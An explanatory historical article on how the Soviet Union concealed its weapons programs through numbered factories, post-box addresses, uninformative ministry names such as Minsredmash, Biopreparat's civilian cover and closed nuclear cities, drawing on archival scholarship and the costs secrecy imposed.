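# Civilian cover organizations and numbered "post box" institutes in Soviet weapons programs

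## What did Soviet weapons secrecy hide, and from whom?

The Soviet Union built one of the largest weapons industries in history and concealed most of it. Officials replaced the names of factories and institutes with numbers, gave ministries titles that didn't let outsiders guess what they made, and put much of the country's biological weapons program inside an organization with a stated civilian purpose. All of these were covers, which here means any names, numbers, affiliations or stories that keep outsiders from learning what an organization does.

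The Soviet state kept more than its weapons secret. Between 1930 and 1941, the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees and published 3,990 of them, about one in eight, according to a count by R. W. Davies that his colleague, the economic historian Mark Harrison, cites in *Secret Leviathan*. Insiders called the rules governing all this the "regime of secrecy", a term that was also secret.

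### Who ran weapons work

The Communist Party set policy and the government ran the factories. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was at the top. The Defense Council, a smaller body usually chaired by the party's general secretary, considered military and military-economic questions. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes it as a working group of the Politburo. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) ranked below the Defense Council and belonged to the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. According to FAS's *Military Industrial Commission*, the VPK dated from the 1950s and arbitrated between the leadership and the ministries that made weapons. It checked whether proposals for new weapons were technically feasible and approved the timetable from research to production.

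Nine defense ministries were responsible for developing and producing Soviet weapons. The CIA Directorate of Intelligence's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* (1986) estimated that there were roughly 50 major design bureaus, about 150 plants that assembled finished weapons, at least 450 military research and development organizations, and thousands of component plants. The Ministry of Defense, as the customer, wrote the requirements and stationed tens of thousands of military representatives at weapons-related facilities to check the goods before the armed forces accepted them.

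Many of these plants also made civilian goods. The ministry responsible for munitions produced bicycles, refrigerators and samovars. The missile plant at Dnepropetrovsk, which the Directorate of Intelligence judged the largest in the world, shared its site with an important tractor producer. A director there could therefore truthfully tell a visitor that his plant made tractors, without mentioning the missiles.

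The KGB, the state security service, guarded the secrecy of the whole complex. Evgenia Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* reconstructs its methods from KGB orders and instructions. Institutions that handled secret papers had a special section, called the "First department" from 1965, which stored the papers and released them only to employees with the right clearance. Three grades of clearance, "secret", "top secret" and "of special importance", needed KGB approval. From 1960, everyone employed at a facility listed as "especially important" had to pass a KGB check, even people who never handled secret documents. A deputy director "for the regime", usually an undercover KGB officer, commanded the First department, the cipher office and the guards.

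First departments also operated in bakeries, dairies and sewing factories, so a plant that had one did not necessarily make weapons. Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, uses the term "parasitic bureaucracy" for offices and paperwork that existed only because of the core regime of secrecy.

### What a cover can hide

A cover can hide a site's existence, location, purpose or activities, and in practice Soviet secrecy could hide some of these without hiding the others. *The numbered factories and other establishments of the Soviet defence industry, 1927–67* (Cooper, Dexter and Harrison, 1999) reports that in the late 1930s Soviet newspapers could mention a numbered factory as long as they left out its name and location. The site at Dnepropetrovsk was an enormous works in a large city, so the state needed to conceal its purpose rather than its existence. Censors concealed even the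 existence of some closed cities, which were restricted settlements around weapons sites.

Rules that the Soviet security police drew up in 1927, which Harrison summarizes in *Secrecy*, classified the location of a defense factory as "secret" and the condition and production plans of military and aviation factories as "top secret". This ranking makes sense because thousands of people in any town can see a factory, and an enemy who learns its location still does not know its output.

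An outsider who sees a fenced compound from a train or an aircraft learns that it exists and where it is, but may have no idea what it is for. Even knowing that its staff work with dangerous bacteria can leave open whether it is a weapons laboratory, since vaccine laboratories handle such bacteria too.

The covers themselves were of three kinds:

- A number in place of a name: the Moscow institute that led work on solid-fueled missiles was NII-1 (scientific research institute no. 1) in official use, with "post box 2227" as its address.
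- An uninformative name: the Ministry of Medium Machine Building was responsible for nuclear weapons.
- A false civilian purpose: Biopreparat, founded in 1973–74, ran much of the biological weapons program while its officials presented it as a civilian pharmaceutical organization.

A post box number hid what an institute did, but anyone who came across it could tell that something was being hidden. A false civilian purpose gave outsiders an explanation, and those who accepted it had no reason to keep asking. It was also harder to maintain, because the organization needed some real civilian work to show and staff who could talk about it. Uninformative names fell somewhere between the two. "Medium machine building" sounded like an ordinary branch of industry but gave a curious person nothing to check.

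### The audiences

The official reason for secrecy was the threat from foreign enemies. Harrison found a rare public statement of this reason in a newspaper from August 1953, which warned that imperialist powers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on subversion and that even trifles could help a spy. The newspaper was the daily of the Noril'sk combine, a forced-labor enterprise that produced nickel, and its editors printed nothing that would reveal the combine's identity, location, owner or products.

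Foreign intelligence services sometimes benefited from carelessness. In the spring of 1937 the heavy industry commissariat (as ministries were then called) published only its civilian output, while the state planning agency published the total for heavy industry. Anyone could subtract the first figure from the second to get the value of defense production. An alarmed official in the planning agency demanded strict punishment for those responsible in industry.

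Weapons secrecy also kept information from the Soviet public. Censors read nearly everything before it was published or broadcast. From 1963, Lezina writes, the authorities also introduced false coordinates on a wide scale and sold the public atlases with misplaced objects, and in 1988 the country's chief cartographer admitted that his service had falsified virtually all public maps. Even people with no interest in weapons could not rely on a street plan.

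The Soviet state also kept secrets from its own ministries and leaders, which surprised historians when they first saw the files. Harrison recounts that in August 1948 the Finance Ministry, which was preparing the national budget, asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards it had in its labor camps. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many finance officials would learn the figures. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that before he became general secretary in 1985, even Politburo members had no access to statistics on the military-industrial complex, and that only two or three people did.

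Institutes also limited what their own junior staff understood of the work, in large part by dividing papers by clearance. These staff worked inside the fence, so a cover could not hide the site's existence from them. Restricting papers this way could also defeat its purpose. Harrison quotes Andrei Zhdanov, the party chief in Leningrad, who complained to party secretaries from the city's secret defense factories in 1936 that the people responsible for carrying out production programs did not know what the programs were, while enemy sources got the information before the party did.

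As Zhdanov's complaint suggests, secrecy inside the state also suited officials for reasons unrelated to any enemy, because it spared them criticism and the need to account for their decisions. Harrison traces this explanation to the sociologist Max Weber. If it is even partly right, a project's secrecy is weak evidence that it involved weapons, and a cover that kept information from Soviet accountants may have hidden nothing from foreign intelligence.

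The last audience was treaty partners, foreign governments with a legal claim to Soviet compliance. They mattered only after the Soviet Union had signed agreements about the weapons in question, when information that had previously been useful intelligence could become evidence of a violation.

### How treaties changed the task

No treaty forbade the Soviet Union from having nuclear weapons. It tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized it as one of five nuclear-weapon states. Soviet leaders wanted other governments to know that the arsenal existed, because it could not deter them otherwise. They kept secret which plants made the nuclear material, where those plants were, how much they produced and how the weapons worked. If a foreign analyst identified a plutonium plant, the Soviet Union lost a military secret but was not exposed as violating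 a treaty.

Biological weapons were in a similar position until the 1970s. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Under its first article, the parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as prophylaxis and protection. The same ban applies to weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Soviet Union was a party from the start and one of the three governments that received other states' ratifications.

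Two features of the convention matter for the history of the covers: it bans activities according to their purpose, and it has no inspection system. It lists no forbidden microbes and does not include research among the activities it names, so a party may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill bombs. Nobody had a right to enter a Soviet laboratory to check. A government that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

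FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces the program back to the 1920s and describes a massive expansion in 1972, when the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Because the convention banned offensive programs outright, the government now had to hide the program's existence as well as its quantities and designs. The buildings, fermenters and thousands of trained biologists needed a false civilian purpose, since a post box number would not explain them. Why Soviet leaders took the risk is still unclear, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not determine what the weapons were for or against whom they would be used. They do think that an American disinformation campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a clandestine program, may have strengthened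 a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

The table of ministries in the CIA Directorate of Intelligence's 1986 overview assigns nuclear weapons to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a fact the agency could publish routinely by then. The table does not assign biological weapons to any ministry. It mentions biological warfare only once, in connection with detectors, which it lists among the products of the electrical equipment ministry. The CIA wrote the overview for open distribution, so the omission does not prove that its analysts knew nothing about the biological weapons program.

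### What the evidence consists of

The best evidence on nuclear, missile and conventional weapons comes from Soviet documents, which began to reach historians after 1991. Access has been uneven, and Cooper and colleagues describe some documents that anyone may read, some that historians may study but not cite, and some that they may quote but not identify. They rank official Soviet documents as the most reliable source, followed by Russian scholars who worked from the archives, and they put less trust in Western intelligence reports, especially German ones from the 1930s and the war. Much of what is known about the KGB's part comes from outside Russia, and Lezina relies heavily on files in Ukrainian and Lithuanian archives. Even a document's title can link an institute to its code, as in a KGB report of July 1987, cited by Siddiqi, whose title names an electrography institute and gives its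 post-box code, G-4602.

Researchers are still identifying Soviet defense establishments. A list of defense factories, institutes and design bureaus had 2,277 entries in 2000, and its July 2026 version, *The Factories, Research and Design Establishments of the Soviet Defence Industry* (Dexter and Rodionov, 2026), has 34,116. The list includes civilian plants that could have switched to military work, and some establishments appear more than once under successive names, so the total is not a count of weapons sites.

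Memoirs, émigré accounts and defectors' testimony fill some of the gaps. Henry Firdman, who worked at a Leningrad microelectronics design bureau from 1959 to 1973, published an account of it in 1984, and Cooper and colleagues draw on him for the classified post-box codes of the late 1960s. Witnesses like him knew their own institutes well, but secrecy between neighboring departments limited what they could know about the rest of the system. Most also wrote or spoke years after the events.

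The record on biological weapons is much poorer. The Russian military's biological archives remain closed, and Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the former program. Since the Yeltsin years, the Russian government's official position has been that the Soviet Union had no offensive biological program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent about a decade on their book and interviewed about a dozen scientists from the program, along with dozens of other sources. They learned far more from interviews than from declassified records, according to FAS. They rate Western intelligence on the subject as thin before 1972, meager and often of dubious value in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. Claims about Biopreparat usually rest on memory, while claims about missile factories can often be checked against a ministry's own files.

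## How did numbers and post-box addresses conceal factories and institutes?

The Soviet state began numbering factories soon after the 1917 revolution because numbers were handier than the old company names people still used for nationalized plants. Secrecy had little to do with it at first. The Duks works in Moscow became State Aircraft Factory no. 1. In Russian, "state aircraft factory" and "state automobile factory" share the abbreviation GAZ, so when the AMO motor works became State Automobile Factory no. 1, Moscow had two plants called GAZ no. 1.

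Cooper and colleagues date the true beginning of the secret system to 1927, a year of heightened concern about defense. That year, officials numbered the core defense factories 1 to 56, and the security police classified the factories' locations. Some of the renumbering was superficial and easy to see through. Aircraft factory no. 3, for example, became no. 23, and no. 4 became no. 24.

A single national series took about a decade to settle. A decree of July 1934 mentions two factories numbered 19, an aircraft-engine works at Perm and a shipbuilding plant. As late as December 1936, a government list gave the Tula gun factory the number 1, which a Moscow aircraft works already held. Cooper and colleagues suspect this was a mistake, since Tula was Russia's oldest arms factory and sometimes headed such lists. A few plants were so well known that hiding them probably served no purpose. The Kirov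 factory in Leningrad kept its name and apparently had no number before the war.

In the late 1930s many civilian plants received military orders, and officials numbered them to make them more secret. During the war officials also added metal, chemical and fuel plants to the series. When industry was evacuated to the east in 1941, many factories took their numbers with them, and their old premises received new numbers if military work continued or resumed there. Moscow's factory no. 1 moved to Kuibyshev on the Volga and was still no. 1 there after the war. By 1945 much of a prewar list of numbers and places would have been wrong, though nothing suggests that officials planned this.

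A single plant's name and number could change several times. One aircraft plant started as a car factory in the Moscow suburb of Fili, became State Automobile Factory no. 2, switched to aircraft as State Aircraft Factory no. 7, and in 1927 became factory no. 22. It kept that number when it moved to Kazan in 1941.

It is still unclear which body assigned the numbers. Cooper and colleagues think Gosplan, the state planning agency, may have done so in the 1930s and during the war, because it also allocated military orders. They have little doubt that the KGB and its predecessors controlled the later post-box numbers. Apparently no two plants with active military orders held the same number at the same time, but some research institutes' numbers overlapped.

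The Interior Ministry, which used prison labor, had a separate series of numbers, in which "corrective-labor camp and construction site no. 817" was the first industrial reactor for plutonium and no. 880 was the design bureau for nuclear weapons. Cooper and colleagues believe that Nikolai Simonov, a Russian historian who worked from the archives, mistook these for ordinary defense-industry numbers.

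### Post boxes and open names

From about the end of the 1940s, the press stopped printing factory numbers, and every defense establishment received a second number for its mail, which did not match its factory or institute number. This was its post box (*pochtovyi yashchik*, or p/ya). Some establishments had a "subscription box" (*abonentnyi yashchik*, or a/ya) instead, and Cooper and colleagues could not find the logic behind the difference.

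Accounts differ on when the factories received mailbox numbers. In *Secrecy*, Harrison writes that the core factories already had them in the late 1920s, but he cites Cooper's guide, which gives the later date. Mailbox numbers were in use before the war, though. Harrison (2012), in *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs*, reports that labor camps apparently first received them in 1939, so that they could subscribe to periodicals without revealing their location.

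The system changed again after the re-establishment of the defense ministries in 1965. Probably in 1967, the KGB introduced codes of one letter and four digits and classified the codes themselves. Many establishments received new open names at this time or permission to use their traditional ones. Previously, outsiders had known an establishment by its number, and its real name had been secret.

In 1989 the government decided to replace post-box numbers with actual names throughout the defense industry. It kept the old designations in use until 1 January 1991 to ease the change. Some survived longer, especially in the nuclear industry, and Russia's Ministry of Defense still numbered its research institutes in the late 1990s.

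The labels of three establishments, all from Cooper and colleagues, show how the layers fitted together:

| Establishment | Number or name | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Missile works at Dnepropetrovsk | factory no. 586 | p/ya 186 |
| Design bureau of the same works | OKB-586 | p/ya 203 |
| Microelectronics bureau in Leningrad, from 1961 | KB-2 | a/ya 155 |
| The same bureau, after 1965 | Leningrad Design Bureau (open) | p/ya G-4783 (secret) |

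At Dnepropetrovsk, the works and its design bureau shared the number 586, so anyone who saw both designations could tell that they belonged together. Their post box numbers, 186 and 203, hid the connection. An outsider who obtained an envelope addressed to post box 186 in Dnepropetrovsk would learn that the city had a secret establishment with that address. He would need a second document to find out that it was factory no. 586, and a third to find out that the factory made missiles. The key that matched one label to another was therefore sensitive. The labor camp administration, which gave its camps both full and "conventional" names, took particular care to protect the key that matched them.

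The Leningrad bureau where Henry Firdman worked began as "special design bureau no. 2", a department-like unit of the Radioelectronics Scientific Research Institute, and outsiders could infer its field from the institute's name. In 1961 it became independent as KB-2, a name that gave no indication of its field. Its open name after 1965, Leningrad Design Bureau, showed only that it was in Leningrad and did design work, so a person who heard it had no particular reason to think of microelectronics or secrecy.

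### What a number gave away

Numbers concealed what a factory or institute produced, and post-box numbers also concealed its links with other establishments. A post-box address still included the city, because mail could not have been delivered without it. The space industry's electromechanics institute, for instance, had the address "Moscow, a/ya 496". The number also marked its holder as secret, so a foreign reader of Soviet mail or newspapers could collect such numbers to list the establishments the state wanted to protect.

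A number or post-box address was not a reliable sign of weapons work, because so many kinds of organization had one, including labor camps. The electrography institute, code G-4602, developed copying machines for the civilian economy and had only a small unit on defense contracts. Outside the defense system, the country's specialized ball-bearing plants were called State Bearings Factory no. 1, no. 2 and so on, which seems to have been just a naming convention.

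An outsider also couldn't tell from the numbers how many defense factories there were. The highest number Cooper and colleagues found was 1127, but they could trace only 607 different numbers in use up to that point. They believe officials left many stretches of the series empty. Someone who took the highest number as the total would have counted nearly twice as many factories as the historians could find. Counting the numbers in use could also give too low a total, because one number could belong to different plants at different times.

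In theory, the open names of the late 1960s solved the marking problem. Cooper and colleagues do not say why the KGB allowed them. Convenience may have been part of the reason, but a dull name also attracts less curiosity than a box number, and officials could still identify the institute exactly by its secret code.

### How many establishments there were

The guide that Cooper and his colleagues started first combined factories with research and design establishments in 2000. It has since grown about fifteenfold, to 34,116 entries in the current version by Dexter and Rodionov. This growth reflects what researchers have found and chosen to include, so it is a poor measure of the defense industry's size at any one date.

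Dexter and Rodionov include many civilian plants because the war showed that almost any establishment could do some military work. They mark plants that did so only during the war and others whose link to defense is doubtful. Some of the listed plants were planned but may never have opened. Plants that changed name or location within a year appear twice, with a code that lets users remove the duplicates.

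A careful count can therefore be very small. In the guide's worked example, sorting, filtering and removing duplicates leaves one central research institute specializing in defense products in 1929, rising to eight in 1936.

Many plants carried a number only during the Second World War, and others only until the mid-1960s. The guide also lists numbered plants whose locations are unknown. Dexter and Rodionov believe that 90 percent of these already appear elsewhere in the list as named factories of a later period, but they have not been able to match them, even with thousands of archival references. This may be due as much to gaps in the surviving records as to how well the numbering system was designed.

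### Living with a post box

In ordinary speech, "post box" came to mean the workplace itself. In *Some pages from the book 39 Years at Top Secret Re*, Alla Valko, an engineer who spent 39 years in closed institutes, recalls puzzling a young woman by saying she used to work at "postal boxes". Valko explains that until the early 1990s this was the general term for factories and organizations in the defense sector. Her claim that practically the whole adult population worked for them is an exaggeration, but it suggests how unremarkable the phrase was to people of her generation.

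Her memories of the work are ordinary too. A department head shouted about her report on breaking sensor pins. When a colleague submitted results based partly on her research to a conference at the Bauman Technical University without naming her, she hurried there with her own reports to claim credit.

Correspondents needed only the box number to send mail. All mail for Tomsk-7, a closed nuclear city, went to one postal box, and Russian Life (1996) reported that people called the entire city "post box". The same arrangement let families write to prisoners without knowing the name of the camp. In a draft order of August 1950, the Interior Ministry told its staff to answer relatives' questions about a prisoner's location only orally, and to give only a postal address. Its example was "town of Kotlas, mailbox no. 420", the address of an invented or anonymous prisoner called Ivan Skvortsov, born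 in 1903.

According to Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, the identity documents of people in closed nuclear towns also concealed where they lived, listing the nearest regional center instead of their real home.

It is harder to establish what employees told their families than what the authorities wanted them to say. The Noril'sk newspaper that warned of foreign subversion in August 1953 also complained about party members who bragged of inside knowledge to friends and relatives, on the telephone and in letters. It told readers not to discuss secret documents "even with the most intimate persons", which suggests that some people did. Staff with access to secrets also signed an undertaking not to disclose them, and the form that one research institute used in 1985 was almost the same as the one issued in 1948. They had a lot to lose, because state security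 could withhold the clearance their careers depended on. Lezina describes access to secret information as both a powerful incentive and a burden for millions of Soviet employees.

### When the camps lost their addresses

The most detailed evidence on the problems these addresses caused comes from labor camps. A decree of June 1947 increased the punishment for disclosing state secrets or losing secret papers, even through carelessness. Within days the Gulag, the Interior Ministry's camp administration, drew up its own list of secrets, with the locations of its camps first. *Secrecy and Transaction Costs* (Harrison 2010) traces the consequences through a single file of ministry correspondence.

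In January 1949 the ministry ordered the camps to identify themselves only by mailbox number in all non-secret correspondence. But the civilian suppliers that sold them fuel and food, the railways that moved their goods and the state bank (Gosbank) that handled their payments all needed to know whom they were dealing with. In February the authorities in Moldavia reported that the local oil distributor was sending back the camps' fuel orders. The orders had to be secret because they contained a delivery address, and the distributor could accept secret orders only from military units. Orders for meat and grain had the same problem.

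Payments also failed, because Gosbank kept its accounts under the camps' full names and refused transfers that carried only a mailbox number. The camps could not give the bank their full names, which were now secret, even though it already had them on file. By August a supply official was reporting a general breakdown in payments for equipment and medical supplies. He also warned that if the Gulag tried to solve this by sending the bank a secret list of camps and their mailbox numbers, ministry rules would forbid anyone to extract the information from it.

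In March 1950, the head of a camp on the Volga pointed out another problem. His office wrote to other government bodies on paper that carried the camp's full name, but posted the letters in envelopes marked with the town and mailbox number. Anyone who had both the letter and its envelope could connect the name to the number, which the system was meant to prevent.

Officials in Moscow considered two solutions. One was to call every camp an army unit, which would let suppliers accept its secret orders. The ministry's finance officials objected that army units could not hold the type of bank account the camps needed, and that the camps would lose 10.6 billion rubles of credit. A Gosbank official named Borychev wrote that everyone knew Gosbank did not fund army units, so the camps' large borrowing would look odd and give away the secret. He recommended mailbox numbers like those used in the defense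 industry.

The ministry kept discussing army units until at least June 1950. It then drafted orders to call each camp an "MVD facility", after the ministry's initials, with a four-digit number. In July a supply official complained that the camps still had not updated their bank details and that Gosbank was charging 100 rubles for every incorrect debit. He asked to keep using the full names and send them by secret courier. The file ends without a clear decision. In the 2012 version of the study, Harrison concludes that officials eventually came to treat the problem as normal.

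He divides the damage into two kinds. Trade became harder because buyers and sellers who wanted a deal, and had state approval for it, could not prove who they were. Decisions also became harder, as senior officials drafted and redrafted orders they never signed while their subordinates wrote to Moscow for an answer. The unresolved larger question also delayed smaller ones. In November 1949 the head of a timber camp asked for permission to order new seals. By late April the ministry had still not decided, although his old seals were no longer fit for use.

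Many people near a camp probably knew what it was, but Harrison argues that this made little difference. A bank clerk who had heard a rumor that mailbox 229 was the Volga camp still needed a document proving it before he could transfer money, and the secrecy rules kept him from seeing such documents.

### Paper that secrecy produced

Secrecy also burdened the offices themselves with paperwork. Siddiqi argues that everyday secrecy came to mean control over objects and rooms, so officials guarded documents as much as the information in them. Instructions issued in 1948 for protecting state secrets at work ran to 47 pages and came with nearly 30 pages of forms. Offices had to keep inventories of secret papers, logs of secret packages and journals of encrypted telegrams.

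In September 1954 an engineer at NII-88, a rocket institute near Moscow, found that two copies of a missile test report were missing from his briefcase. A commission decided that the report contained nothing secret, but the institute kept looking because the report had a secrecy stamp. It extended the search to at least three other institutes, but nobody found the copies.

In 1969, Soviet engineers came back from a machine-tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages, which the ordinary typing pool typed. They then learned that a new order had made all reports on foreign trips secret. Their First Department told them to copy the report out by hand so that the secret typing pool could type it. After the head of the enterprise intervened, the department settled for a stamp on the back of every page certifying that the secret pool had typed it.

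These cases support Siddiqi's argument that such paperwork would have had no reason to exist without the regime of secrecy, but they don't show that all of it was useless. A log of secret packages can reveal that one has gone missing. The stamps on the Paris report, however, protected nothing, since typists without clearance had already read it. The existing research does not show how much of the paperwork was useful. Harrison has estimated the direct burden of secrecy on one small regional bureaucracy and describes it as surprisingly large.

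### The case that the numbers worked

Numbered addresses could work if the right people knew what the numbers stood for. In July 1949 the Interior Ministry's transport section reported that the railways already carried goods from secret construction projects under mailbox numbers. The section's offices along the lines and the station masters knew the numbers, and the transport ministry did not need further details about the senders. Borychev's advice to copy the defense industry also suggests that weapons plants could pay their bills under a box number. If so, the camps' trouble came largely from a badly managed change. The Interior Ministry introduced new labels before giving the bank and the suppliers a lawful way to recognize them.

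The camps also kept running. Harrison judges that the breakdown was more a threat than a reality, because managers bent the rules and told their superiors. His evidence covers one bureaucracy over about eighteen months, with no comparison group and no measure of how much trade was lost. It clearly shows that more secrecy made legitimate business harder, but not whether the secrecy was justified.

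Harrison's 2012 paper sets out what a ruler would have to weigh. Let *x* be the economy's potential output and σ the level of secrecy. Some output, *s*(σ), is lost when managers trade on the side. Secrecy reduces this loss, because illegal buyers and sellers find it harder to identify and trust each other. A further amount, *t*(σ), goes on the costs of official business, and secrecy raises it. The ruler is left with

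*r*(σ) = *x* − *s*(σ) − *t*(σ).

This is largest where −*s*′(σ) = *t*′(σ), meaning that a little more secrecy reduces losses from side trading by exactly as much as it raises the cost of official business. The camp file provides evidence only that *t* rises with secrecy. It provides no evidence about *s* because it contains no reports of illegal trade.

Other evidence on that benefit is mixed. In the late 1930s, some suppliers of non-combat equipment sold goods on the side for more than the Red Army paid. In *Secrecy*, Harrison remembers seeing a Moscow market sell bottle openers made of titanium from a weapons factory. He admits that nobody knows how typical such cases were, and there might have been more without the secrecy.

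Factories also used secrecy against their main customer, the army. An audit in September 1935 criticized defense plants for refusing to show military representatives their production costs on the grounds that these were secret. The army was supposed to pay a price based on those costs, so without them it could not tell whether it was being overcharged. The army knew where factory no. 12 was and what it made, but in 1938 the factory still refused to disclose its costs, even after the defense industry's ministry had agreed to release them.

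This evidence does not measure how well secrecy protected the country from foreign enemies, which was the benefit Soviet officials claimed for it. Historians' difficulty in matching numbers to plants is some evidence that the system could confuse outsiders, but intelligence services were working at the time and had other sources. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, calls secrecy "double-edged" because it let Soviet leaders act decisively without answering to an informed public but also weakened their ability to direct the state. The camp file does not show whether secrecy did more good than harm, because none of its officials explains why the location of a labor camp had to be one of the country's most important secrets.

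## What did the name "Ministry of Medium Machine Building" conceal?

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, shortened in Russian to Minsredmash, ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex and much of the country's civilian nuclear work from 1953 to 1989. The ministries overseeing Soviet defense factories had names, unlike the numbered factories themselves, but this name was one of the least informative.

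### From Beria's committee to a ministry

Soviet research on nuclear weapons began on a small scale in February 1943, in response to intelligence about similar work abroad. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed it from an institute called Laboratory No. 2. The crash program started in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Bukharin, Cochran and Norris (1999), in *New Perspectives on Russia’s Ten Secret Cities*, the government set up two bodies that month, the Special Committee and the First Main Directorate. Neither name mentioned atoms. The committee, under the security police chief Lavrenty Beria, had overall charge of the program. The directorate administered the work, with almost unlimited access to people and materials, and took over dozens of existing institutes, design bureaus and factories.

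Beria's police guarded the program and also helped run it. State security generals held key posts at institutes and plants, and the police could build and run their own nuclear facilities. Bukharin's 2004 article *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* gives several reasons for this, including the demand for absolute secrecy and the police's huge supply of prison labor. At least 15 of 114 labor camps worked on nuclear construction. This may partly explain the secrecy over camp addresses, since anyone who found one of those camps would have been close to finding a nuclear plant.

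A decree of 26 June 1953 created the Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Minsredmash) by combining the First Main Directorate with a sister directorate for missiles and the Interior Ministry's industrial construction administration. Stalin had died that March, and Beria's execution and the purges that followed reduced the number of security officers in the nuclear complex. The program then began to resemble the other defense ministries. The first minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, was an engineer who had run heavy machine building before the war. Efim Slavsky was minister from 1957 to 1986.

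Minsredmash controlled the main steps in making a warhead. Some of its plants enriched uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Others ran reactors that turned uranium into plutonium, separated the plutonium chemically and shaped it into weapon parts. The ministry's institutes designed the warheads, and its plants assembled them. It also supported fundamental research, naval nuclear propulsion and civilian nuclear power. FAS lists a security institute, Eleron, among the ministry's sites.

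By the late 1980s the complex had about 150 institutes and facilities and more than a million employees. Bukharin and colleagues estimated that the ministry made or remade 2,000 to 3,000 warheads a year, assuming a stockpile of 30,000 in 1990 and a warhead life of ten to fifteen years.

The ministry's main departments had numbers. The Fourth Main Directorate ran the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, the Fifth oversaw weapons design, and the Sixth handled assembly.

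### A name from ordinary industry

"Medium machine building" was already a Soviet administrative category before the ministry was founded in 1953. In February 1939 the government split its machine-building commissariat into three, for heavy, medium and general machine building, according to *Ministry of Heavy Machine Building*, a history published by GlobalSecurity. In September 1941 the medium commissariat became the basis of a new commissariat for tanks. Someone who remembered this might have guessed that the new ministry also made tanks.

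Officials also reorganized machine building so often that a new ministry in June 1953 gave outsiders little reason for curiosity. In 1948 a single ministry absorbed several others, and the government abolished it the next year. On 5 March 1953 the heavy machinery ministry merged with the transport engineering ministry. Nothing suggests, though, that anyone planned the timing of the June change.

The name concealed the ministry's purpose but not its existence. It was uninformative rather than false: reactors and warheads are machines, so a visitor could not have shown that the name was a lie. It also did not commit officials to showing visitors a particular product, as a name like "Ministry of Tractors" would have.

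The Ministry of General Machine Building, which ran the space industry, had the same kind of cover name, also reused from 1939. No one could tell from the words "medium" and "general" which ministry built bombs and which built rockets. China followed a similar practice. In November 1956 it created a Third Ministry of Machine Building to oversee its nuclear weapons program, and in February 1958 renamed it the Second Ministry.

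An outsider who knew what Minsredmash did could suspect nuclear work at every site linked to it, a weakness that post-box numbers did not share. Western analysts eventually learned the ministry's role, so its plants needed covers of their own.

### How steam moved a plutonium plant

Planners worried about reconnaissance aircraft before they built the first plutonium plant. They had proposed a remote site near the Ufa River for the plant, code-named Plant 817. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) cites a letter about possible sites that three officials sent to Beria on 25 October 1945. On 14 November, Kurchatov also wrote to Beria, asking him to move the plant.

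According to Kurchatov, whom Bukharin quotes, a plutonium reactor produces so much heat that the first site would have needed cooling towers. He expected the water in them to reach about 80°C and release large quantities of steam, especially in winter, which would give the plant away. A lake would provide enough water to cool the reactor without towers, so there would be no steam.

Kurchatov also answered the main objection, that a reconnaissance pilot could use a lake as a landmark. He found this unconvincing because that small part of the Urals had a great many lakes with similar shapes. He recommended Lake Kyzyltash. The plant, later called Mayak, was built there, and the closed city of Ozersk grew up around it.

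Steam was a signature, analysts' term for a physical trace that reveals an activity from outside. It would have shown any passing pilot that a large, hot plant was running below, even if his map showed nothing there. A lake could only help him find a place he already had a reason to look for. Kurchatov therefore accepted a small risk of revealing the plant's location to hide a sign of what it did.

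Bukharin considers secrecy the main factor in the move. Kurchatov's letter supports this view, but he was writing to the head of the secret police and had good reason to put secrecy first. He also said that a lake would simplify cooling, which mattered to the engineers regardless of secrecy.

The lake could not hide the buildings, and the government banned military and civilian flights over critical nuclear plants and made the plants a priority for air defense. The Mayak complex caused several major environmental disasters. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (Cochran and Norris, 1993) lists an explosion of stored waste there in 1957.

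### Ten cities under other names

The most sensitive plants and institutes were in ten closed cities, deep in the interior and mostly in the Urals and western Siberia. Dense forest and distance from the borders helped to conceal them from spies and gave them some protection from atomic attack. Bukharin lists their names and functions:

| City | Name in open documents | Founded | Main weapons work |
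|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Warhead design and assembly |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-40, then Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium and weapon parts |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Enriched uranium, then warhead assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium, enriched uranium and weapon parts |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium |
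| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Warhead design |

Soviet maps left out the ministry's closed cities, and the government did not officially acknowledge them until 1992. By 1999, about 750,000 people lived in them.

Bukharin and colleagues explain that open documents referred to each secret site by the name of a city 50 to 100 kilometers away and a postal zone number. Like a post-box address, such a name revealed the region and the fact that the site was secret, but hid its exact location and the work done there.

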